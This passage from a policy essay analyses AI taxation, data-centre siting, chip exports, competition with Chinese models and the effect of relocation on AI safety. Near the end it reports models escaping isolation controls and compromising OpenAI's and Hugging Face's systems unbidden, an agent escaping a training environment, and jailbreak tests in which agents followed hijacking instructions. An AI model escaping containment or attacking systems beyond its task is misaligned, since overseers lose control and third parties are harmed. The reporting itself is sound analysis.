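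The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) summarises a statistical analysis by the University of Georgia, which attributed 30% of the state's data centres to the exemption and found that the other 70% would exist without it. The state gave up $474.2 million in revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. If that sum was spread evenly across the data centres, about $330 million went to those that would exist anyway. The 30% estimate is also closer to the findings of research on incentives in general. TIME cites a 2018 paper by the economist Timothy Bartik, which found that incentives decided the location of between 2% and 25% of firms.

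Even 30% is a strong response to a fairly small cost increase. Losing an exemption could raise costs by more than 7%, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. If a 7% cost increase drives away 30% of data centres, each 1% increase drives away about 4% of them. Wilson's study of research credits found that a 1% rise in the cost of research in one state reduced research there by about 2.5%.

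However, a data centre that avoids Georgia can go to Alabama or Texas and keep the same national laws, currency and access to chips. The Georgia estimate is not evidence that the 30% would have gone abroad. Sales tax also applies to every server, so the estimate is better evidence about a compute tax than about a tax on rents.

States are now withdrawing some of these exemptions, which should eventually provide better evidence. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million, but it cost $1.6 billion. TechRadar reports that Ohio repealed it in June 2026, while the National Taxpayers Union, which defends such exemptions, calls the change a moratorium by the governor. Illinois and Arizona have paused theirs. Washington kept its exemption for new investment but limited it for replacement equipment, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026).

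According to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, Virginia kept its exemption but in summer 2026 began taxing data centres' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. This rate is slightly higher than that of the federal tax Representative Salinas has proposed. A site drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction, including abroad. Virginia's tax is too new for anyone to have tested this.

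### Power, permits and time

Tax is seldom the main consideration in choosing a data centre site. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews the research on siting and concludes that power is the dominant constraint, since a large AI facility often needs hundreds of megawatts quickly. Fibre-optic connections rank nearly as high for work that requires fast responses. Tax incentives rank lower, alongside land, permits and political stability.

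Ma also examined how much generating capacity American counties added after their first data centre opened. The estimated increase jumps in the third year, which fits the time it usually takes to build and connect a large power plant. But that year's uncertainty range includes zero, so a three-year delay is plausible but not established. Companies can sometimes avoid the wait. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines.

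Access to power often matters more than tax. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of computers that will be useful for five years. If they stand idle for a year waiting for electricity, the company loses about a fifth of their useful life, or $2 billion. A 7% sales tax on them would cost $0.7 billion, as much as about four months' delay. The 50% rent tax on the strong project in the earlier example cost $0.9 billion, as much as five to six months' delay. A country that could supply power a year sooner might therefore win the project even with the higher tax, and a tax haven without spare electricity would have little to offer. The loss from delay would be even greater in a close race between developers.

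Permits are becoming a larger obstacle to building data centres in the United States. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that legislators in several states have introduced bills to ban new construction and that many towns have imposed moratoriums. Maine's governor vetoed a temporary limit on large data centres. Such restrictions could push computing abroad regardless of tax policy, so it would be hard to tell how much of any later move a new AI tax had caused.

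Developers can also shift computing abroad by adding new capacity there, without moving existing machines. If a developer doubles its computing capacity every year, keeps all its existing computers at home and puts all new ones abroad, half of its capacity will be abroad after one year and three quarters after two.

### Overseas projects and chip export rules

Some of the largest planned sites outside the United States and China are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5,000 megawatts. G42, an Emirati technology group whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser, is building it. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate a 1,000-megawatt section called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up, agreed in November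 2025 to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

Several parties share control of such a site. The local company owns the buildings, and the host government can influence the supply of land and electricity. The American company that uses the computers decides which models to train on them, and the American government decides whether the chips can go there. Energy, investment money and diplomacy led to these projects, and none was a response to an AI tax. The United Arab Emirates has taxed the profits of large multinationals at a minimum of 15% since 2025, so a developer that moved its profits there would not escape tax.

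Almost every frontier developer outside China depends on chips that American companies design, which gives the US government some control over where a departing developer could go. Under the rules in force in early 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, the Gulf states and several dozen other countries, but generally not to Britain, Japan or most of Europe. They also needed one to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, case by case, while keeping much tighter limits on the newest chips.

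A developer that left the United States for London could therefore probably still buy the chips it needed, but one that left for Abu Dhabi would need the US government's approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would use roughly 100 megawatts, a small fraction of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. A developer that moved there to avoid US tax would need further US licences to fill the rest.

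The rules also change often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader system that would have limited chip exports to most countries and required licences to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system. A site takes years to build and equip, so a company planning one has to guess what a later administration will allow, as well as future tax rates. A threatened American tax on overseas data centres adds to the uncertainty.

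### Renting computers from a distance

Researchers do not need to be near the computers that train their models. Someone in San Francisco can use the internet to start a training run in Abu Dhabi, monitor it and download the finished model. Developers already rent much of their computing from cloud companies in this way. The location of a data centre is therefore a poor guide to where the model's designers work or which country receives the profit.

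A tax that depends on where servers are located could move computers abroad while the researchers stay. The country would lose construction work and tax revenue but keep most of the expertise. Leakage measured by training compute could be large, even though the same people would be developing the same models for the same company.

Renting computing power also makes it easier for researchers to leave. A team that moved to a country with little spare electricity could keep using computers in Texas instead of waiting for a new data centre. Export controls restrict renting chips remotely less than moving them abroad, because the rules were designed mainly to control shipments. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

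When a developer uses a data center remotely, the data center's owner can cut off the service, and whoever controls the building may be able to steal the model. The developer therefore has reason to prefer a trusted country for its most valuable training runs, even if computing costs more there.

Computing that serves users is easier to relocate than computing used for training. The work consists of many separate requests, so a company can spread it over several smaller sites, and copying a finished model to another data centre may take only hours. Some of this computing has to stay near customers who need quick responses, or in a particular country because the law requires customers' data to be kept there. The rest can go wherever there is spare capacity, and moving it would not require researchers to change how they build the next model.

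## How foreign rivals could gain without anyone relocating

A tax could strengthen foreign AI developers even if every American laboratory, data centre and founder stayed in the United States. If the tax raised the price of American models, some customers would switch to foreign ones. If it left American developers with less to invest, their models would improve more slowly and their lead would shrink. Most of the concern is about China, whose developers make the best open-weight models.

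### Prices and investment under a rent tax

In theory, a pure rent tax doesn't change a company's most profitable price or which projects are worth funding. But this depends on the government sharing losses and on companies being able to raise money for every worthwhile project, and AI developers may not be able to count on either.

Loss relief affects prices because a developer may sell cheaply now to win customers it hopes to profit from later. Suppose a price cut costs a company $1 billion this year and brings in later profits with a present value of $1.5 billion. Under a 50% rent tax with full relief for losses, the cut costs $0.5 billion and brings in $0.75 billion, so it is still worthwhile. Without relief, it costs the full $1 billion and brings in only $0.75 billion, so the company would keep its price higher, and a foreign competitor could win the customers.

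A revenue tax raises prices more directly, because the company owes it on every sale. If a model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to run, a 5% revenue tax affects the company's pricing as if the running cost had risen to $4.21 ($4 ÷ 0.95). If demand follows a straight line, the company passes on half of that increase and the price rises by about 1%. If each 1% rise in price always loses the same percentage of sales, the most profitable price rises by 5%, to $10.53, and sales fall by about 8%. Some of the lost customers would buy a foreign model, and others would use less AI.

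Limited access to finance mainly affects investment. If outside investors will fund every good project, a tax on past profits doesn't stop the next one. But a company that relies on its own profits has less to invest after paying the tax. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only real revenue from AI leads to more investment. To the extent that this is true, the timing of tax deductions matters a lot.

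For example, suppose a company has $20 billion left after running costs, cannot borrow, and wants to invest as much as possible. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, it can deduct all its investment immediately, so it owes nothing if it invests the full $20 billion. If it must instead spread the deduction over five years at the same rate, it can deduct only a fifth of its investment in the first year, so it can invest only $11.1 billion and owes $8.9 billion in tax. The two taxes are equivalent in theory if the delayed deductions earn interest, but the second cuts this year's investment by 44%.

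An expected rent tax could also reduce how much money developers can raise by selling shares. A developer worth $800 billion can raise $80 billion by selling a tenth of its shares. If investors expect a future rent tax to take a quarter of its value, the same tenth raises only $60 billion. The owners could sell more shares, but they may not want to give up control. A pure cash-flow tax would reduce this problem because the government would pay part of the cost of each project, so the company would need less outside money. The problem is probably smaller for Alphabet or Microsoft, which can fund AI from their other businesses, than for specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

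### How close the substitutes are

When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens of output. That matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 and Opus at 58. A 5% price rise is unlikely to make Opus customers switch, since they already pay twice Kimi's price, but it might lead someone to choose Kimi over GPT-6.1 Sol. Prices per token are only a rough guide, though, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

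*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such scores into time by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and such a lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their lead in development could be longer than these figures.

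The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers slightly older models and puts their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

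The estimate also depends on whether developers can see the tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests, in which case customers would find the models less useful than their scores imply. Similarly, when Epoch's staff gave six leading models 11 tasks drawn from their own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

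### American companies that use Chinese models

Some American companies have already switched to Chinese models for part of their work, without any AI tax. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated the trend. In findings published in November, their Republican chairs attributed it to the models' low cost, near-frontier performance, and the freedom to adapt them. The chairs had noted in an earlier letter that Airbnb's chief executive publicly called Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, "fast and cheap" when explaining why the company chose it.

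Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The total could be as little as $125,000, so the number of families is weak evidence of how much DoorDash relies on Chinese models.

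DoorDash told investigators it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months. The chairs take the six-month figure as a warning about dependence. But if companies can switch most uses away from Chinese models that easily, they can probably switch to Chinese models easily too, so even a modest price difference could eventually lead them to move many routine tasks.

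Chinese developers may earn nothing from the customers that American developers lose. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Running the models on American servers also makes user data less likely to reach China, so the developers may learn little from how customers use their models. That could change. The House chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Moonshot already sells access to Kimi directly.

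The tasks that move first may also be the least profitable. One Interconnects article predicts that open-weight models will gain ground in repetitive automation, and another notes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If the most valuable tasks produce most of the rent, a small price rise would mainly cause American developers to lose sales on which they earned little. The loss would hurt them more if they needed that income to pay for the next model.

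### How much time a tax could cost

A fall in investment can be converted into lost time. Effective computing is the amount of physical computing multiplied by improvements in the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose it grows *g*-fold a year and a tax permanently lowers its level by a share *s*. A developer then reaches each level later than it otherwise would, with a delay in years of

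*T* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

This follows because *T* years of growth must make up for the lost share, so (1 − *s*) × *g*^*T* = 1. If effective computing grows tenfold a year and the tax cuts it by 20%, the delay is 0.097 years, or about 1.2 months.

Tenfold growth is an assumption. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same pace, methods would have to become four times as efficient each year to produce tenfold growth. If methods didn't improve at all, *g* would be 2.5 and the delay from a 20% cut would be almost three months.

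| Cut in effective computing | Delay if growth is 2.5-fold a year | Delay if growth is 4-fold a year | Delay if growth is 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.9 months | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.2 months |
| 40% | 6.7 months | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |

If effective computing grows tenfold a year, a 20% cut delays progress by about 35 days. That is more than a third of the 93 days by which Kimi trailed in December, but less than a fifth of the six- to seven-month gap in cybersecurity. To erase the 93-day lead, a tax would have to reduce effective computing by 44% if growth is tenfold, or by 21% if it is 2.5-fold.

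The earlier estimates of how companies respond to taxes suggest a smaller cut. For a project as profitable as the strong one in the earlier example, a ten-point rent tax is equivalent to adding about six points to an ordinary profit tax. At a semi-elasticity of 2.5, that would reduce foreign investment in such projects by about 14%. If American developers cut their effective computing by the same share, the delay would be about 24 days, assuming effective computing grows tenfold a year. That figure is probably too high for a well-designed rent tax on companies with good access to finance, because some of the 14% would be investment that moved elsewhere rather than stopped.

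It may be wrong, though, to assume that the level falls only once. Lower investment this year can lead to a weaker model and less revenue next year, and so to less investment again. It can also leave developers with less computing for the experiments that lead to better methods. If a tax reduced annual growth from tenfold to ninefold, the delay would increase by about half a month every year and reach nearly three months after five years, which could erase most of today's measured lead.

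The formula also leaves out how a developer uses the computing it still has. A company might protect its largest training run and give up less promising projects, which would shorten the delay to its best model. But losing a few leading researchers could delay a model without reducing computing. *T* measures the delay relative to what American developers would otherwise have achieved, so how much of their lead they lose also depends on whether the tax makes Chinese developers faster or slower.

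### What limits Chinese developers

Extra demand would speed up Chinese developers only if a lack of customers were holding them back, but a lack of chips seems to be the bigger constraint. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of limited computing power, according to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

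Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far from filling the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing as Nvidia. In another Epoch analysis, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing.

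If a Chinese developer served new customers from its own scarce chips, it would have fewer left for training, so more demand could slow its next model. But much of the extra work would run on other companies' chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Chinese models can therefore gain users despite China's chip shortage, though gaining them doesn't ease the shortage.

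More revenue could still help a developer rent chips abroad. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, Chinese developers have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, on chips rented in data centres just outside China, and on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved to block all three. If they succeed, more revenue will buy Chinese developers little extra computing power. If rented chips remain available, Chinese developers could spend the revenue they win from American rivals on larger training runs.

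Capital is the other constraint. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 37 times Alibaba's yearly average. Extra revenue would help, but the House chairs report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing already help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Users who download a model for free also add no revenue.

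Over several years, stronger demand might also encourage investment in Chinese chip factories. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but not to catch up with Nvidia's because of export controls. So for the next few years, a tax that sent customers to Chinese models would probably do more to reduce American revenue than to increase China's computing capacity.

### Slower followers

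Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than their computing alone would suggest. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. If a model's ability depended only on effective computing, and effective computing grew tenfold a year, a developer with one-seventh as much would lag by about ten months. Wang puts the actual lag at six to nine months, and Raschka's figure for Kimi is only three months. This comparison is rough because national totals don't show how much computing each developer uses for its best model. But it fits the view that followers need less computing because they learn from others' work.

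One way foreign rivals could gain is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House chairs say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs. If so, Chinese developers would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly.

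Others doubt that Chinese developers depend so heavily on copying. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) notes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that after American laboratories strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released few notable models for about two months. Many people took this lull as proof that they had relied on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap despite the new defences, and Moonshot attributed the progress of its predecessor, Kimi K3, to original changes in the model's design. This one release is weak evidence, however, because Moonshot could have trained the model partly on American models' outputs collected before the defences improved.

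The effect on the American lead depends on how much of the delay passes on to followers. With the 35-day delay from the earlier example and Kimi's lag of 93 days, the lead would fall to 58 days if Chinese developers learned nothing from American work. If they could advance only by copying it, they would also be delayed by 35 days, so the lead would stay at 93 days and everyone would reach each level of ability later. If half the delay passed on to them, the lead would be about 75 days.

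Stronger defences against copying make the first of these cases more likely. They may put Chinese developers further behind at first, but developers who have learned to progress without American models will lose less time when American progress slows.

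## When a shift abroad makes AI development less safe

A shift of AI development abroad is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to make the world less safe. The tax's effect on safety depends on how much of the lost work reappears elsewhere and on how careful the developers who take it up are.

### How much riskier foreign work would have to be

Suppose a tax reduces development at home by *D* units, each carrying a risk *h*. A unit could be a unit of training compute, and risk means the expected harm from accidents and misuse. If the leakage rate is *L*, development abroad rises by *L* × *D* units, each carrying a risk *f*. Total risk then changes by

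*D* × (*L* × *f* − *h*)

The shift makes AI development safer if this number is below zero, less safe if it is above zero, and neither if it is zero. Development becomes less safe when *L* exceeds *h*/*f*, that is, when foreign work is more than 1/*L* times as risky as the home work it replaces.

In the earlier example, home computing fell by ten units and foreign computing rose by three. If *h* is 1 and foreign work is twice as risky as home work, the tax removes ten units of risk at home and adds six abroad, so total risk falls by four. Total risk would rise only if foreign work were more than 3.3 times as risky.

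| Leakage rate | Total risk rises if foreign work is riskier by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 14% (the average in several carbon studies) | 7.1 |
| 30% | 3.3 |
| 50% (roughly what Giroud and Rauh found between American states) | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

A pure rent tax belongs near the bottom of this table, but the amount of work that moves also matters. In the earlier case, home computing fell by 0.5 units and foreign computing rose by 0.4. If foreign computing were twice as risky per unit, total risk would rise by 0.3 units, which is less than 0.2% of the total of 180 before the tax (100 units at home, plus 40 abroad counted twice).

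The relevant *f* is the risk of the additional foreign work, which may differ from the average risk of foreign work. If an American laboratory moves to London with its staff and safety procedures, *f* is probably close to *h* and the move has little effect on total risk. If its customers switch to a careless foreign competitor, *f* may be much higher. Often both will happen. Suppose ten units of work are lost at home, and two reappear in an equally careful country and one in a less careful country. The work in the less careful country would have to be more than eight times as risky as the home work for total risk to rise.

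The type of work that stops at home also matters, because some of it reduces risk. Suppose eight of the ten lost units each carried a risk of 1, but the other two were safety research that each reduced risk by 2. The average *h* is then 0.4, and at a leakage rate of 30%, total risk rises if foreign work is more than about 1.3 times as risky as ordinary home work. A company short of money might well cut safety research first, since it brings in little revenue.

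### When risks do not add up

The formula treats each unit of work as a separate source of risk. But if the greatest danger comes from whichever developer first builds a system that nobody can control, the leader's practices matter far more than anyone else's. A tax that slowed American developers by a month but left them in front would then change little, while a tax that made them lose the lead could change a great deal.

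The size of the lead may also matter, because a developer with a large lead has time to stop and test. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which each team chooses a safety level *s*, the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. A team's score is its ability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

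Suppose everyone knows that the leader's ability exceeds the next team's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It will do so if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader will therefore lose if it chooses a safety level above Δ/*e*. If a tax reduced the American lead from 93 days to 58, as in one of the earlier cases, the safety level in this model would fall by almost 40%, even though no work had moved and the leakage rate was zero.

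That result probably overstates the effect of a tax. The pressure comes from the closest rival, and a leading American developer's closest rivals are mostly other American developers, which would owe the same tax. The gaps between them would change only if the tax hurt some more than others, for example by straining the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic while Alphabet paid from its other profits.

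Having more developers could increase the risk even if the total amount of work stays the same. If five developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. A sixth such developer raises it to 11.4%. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues on similar grounds that everyone is safer if frontier AI stays concentrated in few places. A company that relocates gives another government influence over a developer. The move could also increase the number of developers, if staff who refuse to relocate start a competitor at home.

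Concentration also has dangers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Someone who fears that a single company or government will misuse AI might therefore welcome some development moving to another democracy.

### Safety practice in the United States

American developers set the value of *h*, and their record is mixed. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. There is no comparable federal law. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release only if their developers agree. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) acknowledges in *The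 AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories still largely set their own rules.

The federal government can also influence AI companies informally. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, one approved customer at a time, because of security concerns. A company that had moved its headquarters and research abroad might find it easier to refuse such a request.

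Even a developer with published safeguards can lose control of its models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company had deliberately relaxed some safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

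In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

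These incidents suggest that *h* is not small, and a larger *h* makes a shift abroad less likely to reduce safety for any given *f*. But they are poor evidence for comparing countries. OpenAI found the escapes, disclosed them and stopped work, while a developer that has reported none may be more careful or may be watching less closely.

American developers also differ in how safely they work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded eight companies in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C or C+. The American developers xAI and Meta scored in the D range, as did China's Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The grades are now a year old and depend partly on how much each company publishes. But on this measure, moving work from Anthropic to xAI would reduce safety about as much as moving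 it to one of the three Chinese companies.

### Allied countries

The European Union has stricter binding rules than the United States. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, test the models and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that sells such models in the EU, wherever it does its research. Several American developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the Act. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Paris or Abu Dhabi would therefore keep most of its European duties if it still sold in Europe.

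Other allies have fewer binding rules. Britain has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, which has more experience with frontier models than almost any other public body. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but the government planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

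A move to one of these countries would probably have little effect on safety, though it could weaken outside testing for a while. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Allies have some of these, but a smaller country would need time to build the rest, and an American agency might not share what it knew about a company that had just left.

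### The Gulf states

Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia is known to have a binding law on the safety of frontier models. The Emirati group G42 signed the voluntary safety commitments that governments and companies agreed to in Seoul in 2024, and it published a safety framework the following year. There is little public evidence of how well Gulf developers follow such commitments, so any estimate of *f* for their own models would be mostly guesswork.

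The projects under way in the Gulf mainly provide computing for American companies, which would still decide how to test their models and when to release them. The additional risk is that the host might steal a model or cut off the service, though the security conditions on American chip licences reduce this risk.

### China

China regulates AI more heavily than many American politicians imply. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion article, says China already has an extensive framework for AI risks. But much of that framework covers the content that models produce for the public, and a model could satisfy those content rules and still be able to help someone attack a power grid. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes 2023 rules that require providers of public AI services to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments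 and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators had planned to require a licence before launch but dropped the idea, apparently to help the industry grow.

The best-known outside test of Chinese models is one CAISI reported in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

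CAISI's tests do not show that *f* is 12 times *h*. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and the models it tested are now out of date. Harm also depends on what a model can do, so a weak model that obeys every malicious request may be less dangerous than a strong one that obeys one in twelve. On the other hand, the leading Chinese developers release the parameters of many of their models. Anyone can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. The same is true of American open-weight models.

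China's shortage of chips limits how much a tax could increase development there. If 5% of the work lost in the United States reappeared in China and the rest stopped, Chinese work would have to be more than 20 times as risky as American work for total risk to rise. The danger would be greater if American developers lost most of their lead, because developers in both countries would then feel pressure to cut corners.

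### The warning that careful developers will fall behind

The claim that caution at home helps careless rivals usually concerns safety rules, not taxes. In the post by Altman and Brockman, OpenAI argues that AI companies need shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. OpenAI does not quantify this disadvantage, which would apply to competition with other American laboratories at least as much as with Chinese ones.

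Companies can also respond to strict rules by moving to where the rules are loosest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that governments and companies will have to weigh this risk against fragmentation, where each country has different rules. OpenAI has raised versions of both concerns. OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later, OpenAI's Lehane called for mandatory national requirements but asked that they not end up "driving innovation overseas".

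OpenAI supports some regulation, but it has a commercial interest in how far the rules extend. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American laboratories are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. OpenAI also proposes banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. The ban could be sensible, but it would also keep out many of OpenAI's foreign competitors.

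Companies have warned about relocation before. Altman suggested in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if regulation went too far, but the company stayed. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that a failure to supply enough energy could force American developers overseas, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. A company can easily make such a warning whether or not it would move.

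The part of OpenAI's warning about time does not apply to a rent tax. A pause delays careful developers by months while careless ones keep working, but both pay a rent tax at the same rate. The tax may even encourage slightly more caution. Suppose a company could earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of testing, but its owners would give up $150 million to avoid the added risk of a disaster. Without a tax, they would skip the tests. With a 50% rent tax, they would gain only $100 million by skipping them, so they would run the tests. This effect disappears if the owners care more about being first than about profit.

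The part about relocation does apply to taxes, because a company can move to avoid a tax as well as a rule. In either case, the harm to safety depends on what the new country requires. An American company that moved to avoid tax might choose a country with stricter safety rules than the United States.

### Abiri's reply

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". The American and Chinese governments both use it. American politicians cite China as a reason for lighter rules, while Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest for technological power. If each government loosens its rules because it expects the other to do so, both countries end up less safe. Abiri argues that the belief is wrong about what abandoning oversight would do for a country's technological lead, innovation and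 national security.

Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that pursues a lead would give up lasting protection for a temporary gain. By the same argument, a country gains little lasting advantage by leaving its AI companies untaxed if rivals catch up within months. But a short lead is also easier to lose, and it could still be decisive if AI begins to speed up its own development. OpenAI expects such self-improvement to increase competitive pressure between developers and between countries.

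On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. The investment argument has the same weakness as Bogenschneider's argument about high-tax countries, since large, rich markets also tend to have more rules. Little of this helps the case for a tax, because a tax doesn't give customers a reason to trust a product, as a safety standard can.

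Abiri argues that deregulation increases the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, from biological weapons later, and eventually from AI that nobody can control. This security argument is the strongest part of the reply, but it hardly applies to tax, because a country that repeals a tax loses revenue rather than the protection a safety rule provides. If a safety rule and a tax each drove the same work abroad, the rule would at least make the remaining work safer, while the tax would do so only if the government spent the revenue on safety.

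### Spending the revenue on safety

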